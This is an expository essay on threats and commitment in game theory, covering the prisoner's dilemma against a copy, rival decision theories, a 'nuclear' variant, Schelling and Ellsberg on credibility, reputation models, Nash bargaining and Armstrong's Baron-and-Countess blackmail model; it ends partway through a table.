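# Threats and Commitment Against a Copy of Oneself

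## The prisoner's dilemma, the copy and the threat

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher framed the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the name and the story about prison sentences. Game theorists normally assume that the players choose independently. A smaller literature, from philosophy journals of the 1960s and 1970s to online forums today, drops that assumption and considers games against a copy, meaning a player who runs the same decision procedure. If the copy is exact and receives the same inputs, it makes the same choice.

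The case for cooperating is much stronger when the opponent is a copy of oneself, but the effect on threats is less obvious. To make a threat is to adopt a policy of harming the other player, while also harming oneself, unless the other player complies. This benefits the threatener only if the other player gives way. A copy, however, will also think of making a threat, and if the copy is inclined to give way, so is the original.

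### The payoffs

In the table, each cell gives the player's own payoff first and the other player's second.

| Own action | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting pays 5 and cooperating pays 3. If the other player defects, defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 0. Defection pays more in both cases, which means it strictly dominates cooperation.

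A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise her payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. An outcome where only one player cooperates is not an equilibrium either, because the cooperator could raise her payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. Only mutual defection is an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. This definition considers a change in one player's action while the other's stays fixed, and it is doubtful that a player can make such a change when the other player is her copy.

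The cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, used these same numbers, in dollars, for an experiment on twenty of his friends. Each replied to his letter with C or D, which counted as a move against all nineteen others. Each would collect $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors made $43 apiece and the cooperators $15. Most of the defectors he quotes gave versions of the dominance argument. Hofstadter had hoped for cooperation, and he complained that even the cooperators had the wrong reasons. One, for example, did not want to go on record as a defector in an international journal. The split also shows that twenty bright people given the same letter are not copies of one another in the sense that matters here.

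### Playing against a copy

Now suppose the other player is an exact copy who receives exactly the same inputs. The two players can no longer choose differently, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, worth 3 to each, and mutual defection, worth 1 to each. The dominance argument compared 5 with 3 and 1 with 0, but the 5 and the 0 are payoffs from outcomes that can no longer occur.

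"Exactly the same inputs" is a demanding condition. If one player learns that she moves first, or sees a different number on the door of her room, the procedure may give the two players different answers. Later sections take up that case. The copies may also choose differently if they settle on the same probability *p* of cooperating and then roll dice separately. Hofstadter worked out that each player's expected payoff is then 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which rises from 1 at *p* = 0 to 3 at *p* = 1, so randomising gains nothing over certain cooperation in this game.

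Hofstadter reached the same conclusion without assuming that the players are copies. Two students in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating, because the problem has one right answer. If reasoning also determines what to do in a symmetric dilemma, all fully rational players will choose the same action, and they should cooperate because they do better if all cooperate than if all defect. He called players superrational if they reason this way, expect the others to do so, and expect the others to share that expectation. On his view, a superrational player should cooperate even when the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes on her desk, because they will have followed the same reasoning.

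The argument's first step is that both players will choose alike. Hofstadter has to assume that reason dictates a single answer to get this, whereas with an exact copy the sameness is built in. The second step goes from "we will choose alike" to "so I should compare only the outcomes where we choose alike". The argument still needs this step with an exact copy, and critics of reasoning from symmetry attack it in both settings.

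Philosophers had been arguing about that step through a different puzzle, Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player sees $1,000 in a transparent box next to an opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she expected the player to leave the $1,000 behind. Taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking the opaque one alone, but the players who find the million are mostly those who leave the $1,000. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of this puzzle. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, went further and argued that they are the same problem. In his version, each prisoner can take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines to take the $1,000. One way to predict what a person will do is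 to build a replica and watch it, and the other prisoner, who faces the same choice, can serve as the replica.

Even a poor replica can lead the two ways of reasoning to different choices. Lewis calculated that this happens once the average reliability of the prediction exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. For prizes of a thousand and a million, that is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. The 3, 0, 5, 1 game requires a more reliable replica. If the other player matches one's choice with probability *q*, whichever choice it is, then cooperating has a conditional expected payoff of 3*q* and defecting has one of 5 − 4*q*, so cooperating is better only when *q* is above 5/7, about 0.71. This threshold is higher because the temptation to defect is large relative to the payoff from mutual cooperation.

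Lewis would have defected no matter how alike the players were or how certain they were of deciding alike. Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis had failed to accept the force of his own points. He argued that if I have an exact double elsewhere in the universe, I ensure that a stone flies there when I throw one here. He called this "quasi-causing" and said that, although it is not causation, it is just as good for getting things done.

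### Four decision theories

Lewis and Leslie's underlying disagreement is about what "if" should mean in the question "what happens if I cooperate?" It has a different meaning in each of four decision theories.

Under **causal decision theory**, an agent ranks acts by what they would cause, and holds fixed everything her act cannot influence. The copy is in another room, so she treats its choice as fixed. Let *p* be her probability that the copy cooperates. Her expected payoff is 3*p* if she cooperates and 1 + 4*p* if she defects, so defecting is better by 1 + *p*, whatever she believes about the copy. The copy makes the same calculation, so both defect and get 1.

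Under **evidential decision theory**, she ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that she had performed them. Since her exact copy does whatever she does, learning that she cooperated is worth 3 and learning that she defected is worth 1, so she cooperates. Critics point to cases where an act is correlated with an outcome but does not cause it. If a hidden lesion causes both a fondness for smoking and cancer, abstaining may be good news about the lesion, but it does not prevent cancer.

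Under **functional decision theory**, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best result, wherever that procedure runs. Her choice matches her twin's because both compute the same function, just as two sound calculators agree on a sum. She therefore compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. She also smokes in the lesion case, because the lesion does not compute her decision. However, if the procedure in fact outputs "defect", it does so as a matter of logic, so asking what would follow from its outputting "cooperate" means supposing something contradictory. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this. Schwarz's critical review, *On Functional Decision Theory*, traces the theory to the idea that one should measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour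 by how good it is for the agent. Causal theorists reject that idea. They grant that people who leave the $1,000 behind tend to get rich, but still call the choice irrational.

Wei Dai proposed **updateless decision theory** in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Dai's agent knows its own source code and considers what would follow from each possible output in every computation that contains or mirrors that code. It reasons from the beliefs it held before it learned its situation. In the plain dilemma the agent has nothing to learn before it chooses, so it cooperates and gets a payoff of 3, much as a functional or evidential reasoner would. The theories differ once players can respond to what they observe, as with a threat, which is a plan for such a response.

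### A third action

The nuclear prisoner's dilemma adds one option, Nuke. If either player chooses it, both get −100.

| Own action | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other nukes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −100, −100 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −100, −100 |
| Nuke | −100, −100 | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

The idea comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An early written version is Armstrong (2010), *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, where the ruinous payoff is minus infinity. The payoff of −100 appears in a passage by Yudkowsky quoted in a 2025 LessWrong question, *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”*. The finite number is easier to work with, because if ruin were infinitely bad, even the slightest chance of it would outweigh a gain of two points.

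Nuke never benefits a player who chooses it as a bare action. It is the worst reply to a cooperator or a defector, and if the other player nukes, every reply gives the same payoff. Both players nuking is therefore a second Nash equilibrium, since neither can do better by changing only their own action. But two exact copies choosing among bare actions get 3 each if they cooperate, 1 if they defect and −100 if they nuke, so the new option gives them no reason to stop cooperating.

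Nuke becomes interesting when a player can make it conditional. An exploitative threat would be "cooperate while I defect, or I nuke". The other player gets 0 if she complies and −100 if she refuses, so if she believes the threat she complies, and the threatener gets 5. A deterrent threat would be "I cooperate, but I nuke defectors". The other player now gets 3 if she complies and still gets −100 if she refuses, so she cooperates and both players get 3.

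The exploitative and deterrent threats involve the same harm, but they differ in where compliance leaves the other player. A natural baseline is mutual defection, the outcome without any threats. Compared with that, giving in to the exploitative threat leaves the other player one point worse off and the threatener four points better off, while complying with the deterrent threat leaves both two points better off. Some writers would not call the deterrent policy a threat at all, and whether it counts as one depends on the choice of baseline.

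### Policies and acts

Both announcements describe a policy, which is a rule that gives an act for every situation the player might face. To follow a conditional policy, the threatener must be able to see or predict the other player's move. The other player must also have some way of knowing the policy. *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* reproduces a passage in which Yudkowsky supposes that the players are programs that can read each other's code, or political actors with a record of doing what they say.

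A policy can be worth adopting even if it includes an act that would be terrible to carry out. Suppose a player has adopted the deterrent policy and the other player defects anyway. Nuking now brings −100, while defecting would bring 1, so carrying out the threat leaves the player 101 points worse off and repairs nothing. The policy may still be worth having, because a player whose threat works never has to carry it out. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a more everyday example. Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, revenge only makes her worse off. But if Bob would hardly ever steal from someone who takes revenge, an updateless reasoner considers it rational for Alice to be such a person.

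In the nuclear game, the payoffs determine how rare defiance must be for a threat to be better than mutual defection. If *d* is the chance that the other player defies the threat, the deterrent policy has an expected payoff of 3 − 103*d*, which exceeds the 1 from mutual defection only if *d* is below about 1.9 per cent. The exploitative policy has an expected payoff of 5 − 105*d*, so its limit is about 3.8 per cent. The exploiter can tolerate more defiance because the prize is larger, but there is no reason to expect defiance to be equally common under both policies, since a victim who complies gets 0 and a deterred player gets 3.

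Choosing acts one at a time can go wrong even without an opponent. In another example from the *Updateless Decision Theory* entry, someone flips a coin, shows it to an agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently on seeing the other face. Under an early version of the theory, which picked each act separately, the agent could choose $10 because it expected its counterpart who saw the other face to do the same. Under the revised version, the agent picks one rule covering both faces and always takes $20.

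In "reaction-aware" analysis, a descriptive label rather than an established term, a reasoner judges each policy by how the other player would respond on knowing or predicting it. Standard game theorists also consider responses, but they require that the threatener would have reason to carry out the threat if the moment came. A reaction-aware reasoner drops that requirement and looks at the policy's payoff. By that measure the exploitative threat looks excellent, because it yields 5 against anyone who takes it as given and chooses their best response. Armstrong modelled such a pairing, with a Baron who sets the rule and a Countess who can only respond to it.

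A player and its copy have the same policies to choose from and the same reasons for choosing among them, so an analysis that supports an exploitative threat by one also supports the same threat by the other. This raises the question of whether either player gains anything by making the threat.

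## Credibility and commitment in standard game theory

The exploitative threat yields 5 points against anyone who believes it. Carrying it out would leave the threatener 101 points worse off, so when the players are ordinary strangers, the other player has reason to doubt it. Whether the threat is credible depends on the order of moves and on what the threatener can do beforehand to commit herself to it.

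### When both players move at once

If the players choose simultaneously, neither can make her action depend on the other's, so a conditional threat is impossible. The nuclear game then has only two Nash equilibria, (Defect, Defect) and (Nuke, Nuke), even if the players may randomise. If there is any chance that the other player will not nuke, defecting is strictly better than either alternative. A player will therefore choose another action only if she is certain that the other will nuke, and the other will nuke for certain only if she is equally certain that the first player will.

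The second equilibrium is hard to take seriously, because Defect weakly dominates Nuke: it never pays less and sometimes pays more.

In 1975, the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a test that excludes equilibria like this one. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if each player's strategy remains a best response when the other player might make certain mistakes, as the chance of those mistakes shrinks towards zero. Suppose the other player intends to nuke, but her hand slips to Cooperate with probability *e* and to Defect with probability *e*. Nuking in return still yields −100, but defecting yields −100 + 206*e*, which is higher for any positive *e*. Other patterns of slips give the same ranking, so (Nuke, Nuke) fails the test. Mutual defection passes because, against a player who intends to defect and slips to each other action with probability *e*, defecting yields 1 − 97*e*,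 cooperating yields −97*e*, and nuking yields −100.

So in simultaneous play the third action changes nothing. The players end up at 1 each, as they would in the ordinary dilemma.

### When one player moves first

Suppose one player moves first and the other sees his move before she responds. Her strategy is a rule that gives an action for each of his three possible moves, so she has 27 rules to choose from. If he nukes, her response makes no difference, so only her responses to Cooperate and Defect matter. Four of her rules are the most important here.

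| Responder's rule | First mover's best move | Payoffs (first mover, responder) | Nash equilibrium? | Subgame perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | 1, 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Defect if he cooperates, nuke if he defects | Cooperate | 0, 5 | Yes | No |
| Cooperate if he cooperates, defect if he defects | Cooperate | 3, 3 | No | No |
| Cooperate if he cooperates, nuke if he defects | Cooperate | 3, 3 | No | No |

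The exploitative threat is in the second row. The first mover's best reply is to cooperate, which gives the responder 5, the highest payoff in the game. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the threat is part of a Nash equilibrium.

But this equilibrium depends on the responder making a choice she would not want to make. If the first mover defected, she would defect and get 1 rather than accept −100. Subgame perfection, which Selten introduced in 1965, rules out such equilibria by requiring each player's strategy to be a best response from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach. One finds the solution by working backwards. The responder defects either way, because 5 is more than 3 if the first mover cooperates, and 1 is more than −100 if he defects. The first mover therefore expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so he defects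 and both get 1.

The third row is the promise "I cooperate if you do." It would make both players better off than they are under mutual defection, yet it isn't even a Nash equilibrium, because once the first mover has cooperated, the responder can defect and get 5 instead of 3. The exploitative threat avoids this problem because nobody defies it in equilibrium, so the responder never has to give up 101 points to punish. She would have to give up 2 points to keep her promise every time it worked. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, states the general rule that the maker has to give something up when a threat fails or a promise succeeds.

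The deterrent policy in the last row, "I cooperate, but I nuke defectors", combines a threat with a promise to cooperate. The promise fails the test for a Nash equilibrium, because a responder who sees her opponent cooperate always does better by defecting. No Nash equilibrium of the game with turns therefore leads to mutual cooperation. The exploitative version of the threat does pass the test, although it is less fair.

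Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a small game in which one player needs both a threat and a promise. She must threaten mutual harm if the other player takes his favourite action, and promise not to exploit him if he gives it up. The threat alone would fail because he would expect to be exploited if he complied, and he would prefer mutual harm to that. In the nuclear game, ruin is so much worse than exploitation that the threat is enough by itself, provided he believes it.

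### Binding oneself

Schelling's main subject was how to make such a threat believable. The threatener has no incentive to carry it out but does have an incentive to bind herself to do so. Schelling concluded that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", because a player who can no longer back down can leave the last decision to her opponent.

In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 he would now lose $2,000, so his refusal is sincere, and the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

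The same device works in the nuclear game. Suppose the responder can post a bond that she loses if she breaks her word. The exploitative threat is credible only if the bond is worth more than 101 points, the difference between her payoffs from defecting and from nuking after the first mover defects. A bond worth more than 2 points makes the promise credible. This smaller bond is enough for mutual cooperation without a threat to nuke, because a first mover who trusts the promise expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting. A self-interested responder who could post a large enough bond would still choose the threat, which gives her 5 points instead of 3.

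Schelling pointed out that bonds of this kind can be renegotiated. The seller of the house can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. The nuclear bond has the same weakness. If the responder nukes as promised, the bondholder collects nothing, so the bondholder should accept a small fee to release her. Both players would be willing to pay it, since each gains 101 points if she defects instead. A first mover who foresees this has little reason to fear the bond. Schelling suggested making the third party hard to reach, betting with many people at once, or using an institution with a reputation for never renegotiating.

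A player can also remove her own options. Slantchev illustrates this with a crisis game in which each side either escalates or backs down. If both escalate, each gets −5. A side that escalates alone gets 1 and the other gets −1, and both get 0 if neither escalates. In the equilibrium where the sides randomise, each escalates with probability 1/5, so both escalate 4 per cent of the time and each side's expected payoff is −0.2. Now suppose one side can first give up the option of backing down, visibly and irreversibly. The other side must then choose between −5 and −1, so it backs down and the committed side gets 1. This outcome is subgame perfect because the committed side can no longer back down, even if it would prefer to.

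In the nuclear game, giving up the wrong option would be a bad mistake for the responder. Suppose she gives up Defect and keeps only Cooperate and Nuke. If the first mover defects, she now chooses between 0 and −100, so she cooperates. He foresees this, defects and gets 5. To benefit from the exploitative threat, she has to make nuking unavoidable if he defects while staying free to defect if he cooperates. Schelling made this distinction in his own games, where committing to an action gives a player no more than the advantage of moving first, whereas a threat requires committing to a conditional choice.

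A machine could supply the condition. Slantchev discusses systems that retaliate automatically, such as the doomsday device in *Dr. Strangelove*, and warns that a detector sensitive enough to catch every attack will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a falling satellite. In the nuclear game, a false alarm after the first mover has cooperated is as bad for the responder as defiance, so the earlier limit of about 3.8 per cent applies to false alarms too. If the chance of a false alarm is *m*, the first mover's expected payoff from cooperating falls from 0 to −100*m*, which makes cooperating less attractive but still better than certain ruin.

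Schelling recommended that the intended victim carry out the forbidden act, or commit to it, before the threat arrives, so that the threatener can only bring about the harm she wanted to use as leverage. His examples include traffic police who write the car's licence number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver, which makes it pointless for the driver to threaten them. Being hard to contact also helps the victim, but only before the threatener has committed herself. If both sides commit before hearing from each other, as when two letters containing final offers cross in the post, they may be stuck with an outcome neither wanted.

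### How much doubt is enough

All these devices aim to make punishment certain, which is more than a threatener needs. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture first delivered in 1959, uses a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts the result or punishes. The threatener only has to make punishment plausible enough for the victim to give in, and the payoffs determine how plausible it must be.

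Let *t* be the first mover's probability that the responder will nuke him if he defects. He expects her to defect in all other cases. If he complies with the exploitative threat, he gets 0, and if he defies it, his expected payoff is 1 − 101*t*. He should comply when *t* is greater than 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. More generally, the critical probability is the victim's gain from unpunished defiance divided by the amount by which punishment would lower his payoff. If the ruinous payoff were −10 instead of −100, it would be 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

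The subgame-perfect result of 1 each therefore holds only if the first mover is more than 99 per cent confident that the responder will do what is best for her after he defects. A responder who would never nuke anyone can still get 5 if her opponent thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that she is a fanatic. Two of Ellsberg's four techniques rely on such doubts: making the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener, and appearing irrational (or, as in Hitler's case, actually being irrational). The other two, binding oneself irrevocably and putting up forfeits, change what the threatener can do or wants to do.

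The threatener can also choose the probability herself. Schelling's (1959) *Randomization of threats and promises* explained that players in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, randomise to prevent their opponents from predicting them. A threatener who randomises, by contrast, needs her victim to know the odds. Suppose the responder connects Nuke to a device that fires 2 per cent of the time, and only if the first mover defects. His expected payoff from defecting is then −1.02, so he complies. If he defects anyway, she loses 2.02 points on average by letting the device run, instead of 101.

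That makes the threat much easier to believe, but she still needs commitment. If she rolls a die herself and the result calls for nuking, she again faces a loss of 101 points and has every reason to ignore the roll. Schelling remarks in his earlier essay that a threat that succeeds does not have to be carried out, so it can be too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. The victim has less reason to doubt a small chance of being nuked, and it still frightens him enough.

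### Reputation and the chain store

A threatener who expects to meet other victims has another reason to carry out her threat, which is to frighten them. Selten (1974) examined this idea in *The Chain Store Paradox*, where a chain store has branches in many towns and faces one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, and each sees what happened before. If one enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both firms.

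In the only subgame-perfect outcome of Selten's chain-store game, every competitor enters and the chain never fights. This follows by backward induction. In the last town the chain has no later entrants to deter, so it will share the market, and the last competitor will enter. A price war in the second-last town cannot change this, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same argument applies to every earlier town. Yet it seems sensible for the chain to fight the first few entrants so that the rest stay away. Selten called this conflict between backward induction and plausible behaviour a paradox, and thought that explaining what people do would require a theory of limited rationality.

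Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, pointed out a strange consequence of the solution. Even if the chain has fought every competitor so far, the next one will still expect it to share the market, because the theory gives competitors no way to learn from behaviour that it rules out. Milgrom and Roberts traced this to the assumption of common knowledge: everyone knows that sharing is the chain's best response to entry, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

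The result changes if competitors have even a small doubt that the chain prefers sharing to fighting. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, assumed that competitors give some probability to the chain being "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting. A competitor gets 0 if it stays out, *b* if it enters and the chain shares, and *b* − 1 if it enters and the chain fights, where *b* is between 0 and 1. An ordinary, "weak" chain gets 0 if it shares, −1 if it fights, and more than 1 if the competitor stays out.

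A weak chain can now gain by imitating a strong one, because sharing even one market would show every later competitor that it is weak, while fighting keeps them unsure or makes them more worried. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, a competitor with *n* markets left, including his own, stays out if he puts the probability that the chain is strong above *b* to the power *n*. With *b* at 1/2 and an initial probability of 1/10, nobody enters until the last three markets, however many came before. If the first of those three competitors enters, a weak chain fights with probability 1/3. If the chain does fight, the next competitor raises his estimate that it is strong from 10 to 25 per cent. Even if the initial probability is only one in a thousand, everyone stays out until the last nine markets.

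Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result with a different kind of doubt, in which competitors think the firm may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. As these doubts shrink towards zero, price wars become vanishingly rare, but the chance that the prospect of one keeps competitors out does not go to zero. Both papers preserve the ordinary idea of reputation, but they make it depend on what the players do not know about each other.

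It is difficult to build a reputation in the nuclear game. In Kreps and Wilson's model, the chain gains more from keeping one competitor out than it loses in one fight. In the nuclear game, a responder who nukes one defector loses 101 points and gains only 4 from each later victim who submits, since she gets 5 instead of 1. She needs at least 26 submissive victims to make up the loss, assuming there is still someone left to play with.

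Two players with the same incentive to build a reputation for toughness do not necessarily deter each other. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, a single competitor has repeated chances to enter a market, and each firm is unsure of the other's payoffs. Both may keep fighting, hoping the other will give in first, even when it is almost certain at the start that each will lose money in the short run.

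### Binding threats on both sides

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash proposed a model in which both players make binding threats. First, each player chooses an action that she must carry out if the two fail to agree. Then they bargain over a joint plan, which may include tossing coins, and any agreement is enforceable. The threats set the disagreement point, which is the players' payoffs if bargaining fails. For the bargaining stage, Nash used the solution from his earlier paper, *The Bargaining Problem*, in which the players choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point.

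For the nuclear game, each pair of threats leads to the following agreement.

| Own threat | Other threatens Cooperate | Other threatens Defect | Other threatens Nuke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Nuke | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

If both players threaten to defect, the disagreement point is 1 each. Mutual cooperation then gives each a gain of 2, and no other plan gives a larger product of gains. If either threatens to nuke, the disagreement point is −100 each and mutual cooperation gives each a gain of 103, so they still agree to cooperate. A player does worse only if she threatens to cooperate while the other threatens to defect, because she would get 0 if the talks failed.

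Each player can therefore guarantee herself 3 by threatening to nuke, whatever the other does. No plan in this game gives the two players more than 6 in total, so each player gets exactly 3 in every equilibrium of the threat stage. The exploitative demand for 5 fails because the other player can make an equally damaging threat.

The threats cancel only because ruin is equally bad for both players. Suppose instead that Nuke leaves one player at −10 and the other at −100. If the first player threatens it, mutual cooperation gives gains over that outcome of 13 and 103, with a product of 1,339. The plan in which she defects and the other player cooperates gives gains of 15 and 100, with a product of 1,500. No other plan has a higher product, so she gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In Nash's model, a player profits from a threat when she can bear its consequences more easily than her opponent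 can.

The obvious objection to Nash is that he assumed threats are credible. After the talks fail, both players would rather not carry out their threats, so someone has to force them to. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, applied similar reasoning to repeated games in which the players can sign contracts, and argued that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off setting. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, modelled the bargaining as alternating offers with a risk of breakdown, both with and without commitment, and got different results from the standard models unless they added assumptions.

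The objection to binding threats matters less in this symmetric game. If the players cannot commit to threats and would defect after a failed negotiation, the disagreement point is 1 each, and Nash's solution still gives them 3 each. But they do need the agreement to be enforceable. Otherwise, each would agree to cooperate and then defect, for the same reason that the responder broke her promise.

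### An opponent who chooses independently

Nash's players get the same payoffs as Hofstadter's superrational players, but they cooperate because their threats are equally strong and someone enforces the deal, not because they expect to reason alike. Nash's calculation would be the same even if his players reasoned in completely different ways.

The rest of the standard analysis also assumes that players choose independently. The test for a Nash equilibrium changes one player's strategy while holding the others fixed. Trembling-hand perfection allows for mistakes but assumes that each player's mistakes are independent of the others'.

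In the version with turns, the responder's action depends on the first mover's, but her rule for responding does not. When he considers defecting instead of cooperating, he holds her rule fixed, and when she considers changing her rule, she holds his strategy fixed. A causal decision theorist would approve, because one player's private deliberation does not cause the other to adopt a different rule. If the players are copies, though, the considerations that lead one of them to adopt a rule may lead the other to adopt it too.

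Copies would also find it hard to exploit uncertainty about each other. A weak chain store profits because competitors cannot tell whether it is strong, and Ellsberg's threatener can pretend to be mad. But a first mover who knows that the responder runs the same decision procedure as he does can ask what he would do in her position after a defection. If he would nuke, he can conclude that she means her threat, and if he would defect, that she is bluffing.

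Some game theorists have given up the equilibrium approach. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that in games where the players move in turn and see every move, each player should treat the game as an individual decision problem, assigning a subjective probability to every later choice and working backwards. A player can then use whatever she knows about her opponent, including that he is her copy. But this method treats the opponent's later choices as events to predict. If her copy is choosing a policy at the same moment and for the same reasons, she cannot settle what he will do before she has settled what to do herself.

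## Choosing a reaction instead of an action

When both players choose policies, each has to predict a choice that depends on her own. This difficulty disappears if one player chooses a policy and the other chooses only an action. Yudkowsky presented a model of blackmail of this kind at a workshop of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation in California, and Armstrong (2010) wrote it up in *The Blackmail Equation*.

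### The Baron and the Countess

The Countess of Rectitude has had an affair with Baron Chastity, who threatens to reveal it unless she pays him. In the table, the Baron's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Baron's action | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Stay silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

A payment moves 10 points from her to him, and revelation costs each of them 100.

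The Countess can pay or not pay. The Baron acts after her, like the responder in the game with turns, so he can choose a reaction rule, a function from her action to his. Armstrong calls such a rule a "tactic" and lists four.

| Baron's rule | If she pays | If she does not pay | Her best reply | Payoffs (Baron, Countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Stay silent | Do not pay | 0, 0 |
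| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Do not pay | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | Stay silent | Stay silent | Do not pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Stay silent | Reveal | Pay | 10, −10 |

The Countess pays only under the blackmail rule, where she would lose 100 by refusing and 10 by paying. Blackmail is the only rule that gives the Baron more than 0, so he adopts it, she pays, and the affair stays secret.

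The Baron would lose 100 points by carrying out the threat, but this doesn't affect his choice, because she pays. Armstrong points out that the Baron could also threaten to burn down his own palace and kill his dogs. Nothing would change as long as he could still commit to doing it.

### How the Baron compares rules

The Baron has to predict the Countess while she tries to predict him, which seems to create an endless regress. Armstrong's Baron avoids this by assuming, for each rule he considers, that she would expect him to follow it. For example, when he considers keeping quiet whatever she does, he assumes that she would expect his silence and keep her money.

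Blackmail looks attractive only because the Baron lets her action change with his rule, so that blackmail gives him 10 and not-a-word gives him 0. Suppose he instead held her action fixed while he compared rules, as in the test for a Nash equilibrium. If she is going to pay, both rules give him 10. If she isn't, blackmail gives him −100 and not-a-word gives him 0. Blackmail would then never be better and might be much worse.

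Armstrong also wrote the two players as programs that have each other's source code. Slightly simplified, they are:

```
Baron(Countess's code):
    check from her code that she will treat his rule as fixed
    if so, for each of his four rules r:
        a = Countess(r, Baron's code)
        value of r = his payoff if she does a and he answers with r(a)
    return the rule with the highest value

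Countess(what she knows, Baron's code):
    if what she knows includes his rule, let r be that rule
    if not, let r = Baron(Countess's code)
    for each action a in {pay, do not pay}:
        value of a = her payoff if she does a and he answers with r(a)
    return the action with the highest value
```

The Baron runs the Countess's program four times, giving it a different rule he might follow each time. Because her program already has his rule, it doesn't need to run his program, and the calculation ends. If her program isn't given his rule, it runs his program to find it and then picks her best action against it. Both players predict each other correctly. But Armstrong warned that these programs do badly against other kinds of player and may run forever.

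### Superior epistemic vantage

Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position "superior epistemic vantage". Armstrong gives two sets of conditions for it. If the players are people, the Baron has to act after the Countess, so that only he can react to the other player. He must also be able to commit to a rule, and she must find the commitment plausible. If they are programs, they exchange source code, both are rational, and only the Baron has conditional options. The Countess must treat his decision as a fact she cannot influence, and he must model her as doing so.

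A commenter under the post thought "epistemic" was the wrong word, which seems right, because the Countess can read the Baron's code and work out his rule. She is weak because she accepts whatever rule she finds and chooses her best response to it. Armstrong allows her to imagine the Baron choosing differently, and even to have a dozen more options, provided both players know that none of this will affect her decision.

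The vantage need not hurt the follower. Armstrong observes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem also has it. The predictor's rule is to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for players who will leave the $1,000 behind. The player has no rule of the form "if the predictor does that, I will take both boxes", so he takes the predictor's rule as given and chooses $1,000,000 over $1,000.

A third player can also hold the vantage over the Baron. In Armstrong's example, the Countess's brother, the Archduke of Respectability, announces that he will shoot the Baron for adopting the blackmail or blabbermouth rule and otherwise leave him alone. The Baron now has to take the Archduke's rule as given, and the best he can get is 0. Mathematicians have studied such hierarchies in general. *Static multilevel reverse Stackelberg games* (2022) covers a three-level case in which the top player fixes a reaction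 rule, leaving the other two with a two-level problem like that of the Baron and Countess.

One commenter suggested a simpler threat, that the Archduke will shoot the Baron if he reveals the affair. If the Countess knew about this threat, she would stop believing the Baron's. That may work on a real blackmailer, but it fails in Armstrong's model, because a Baron who can commit to anything can commit to revealing the affair even if he gets shot for it. The Archduke's original threat works because he punishes the Baron for adopting the rule, which the Baron has to do to get the money.

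### The prisoner's dilemma with and without Nuke

In his follow-up post on the nuclear game, Armstrong first put the Baron and the Countess into an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The Countess chooses an action, and the Baron again has four rules to choose from.

| Baron's rule | If she cooperates | If she defects | Her best reply | Payoffs (Baron, Countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
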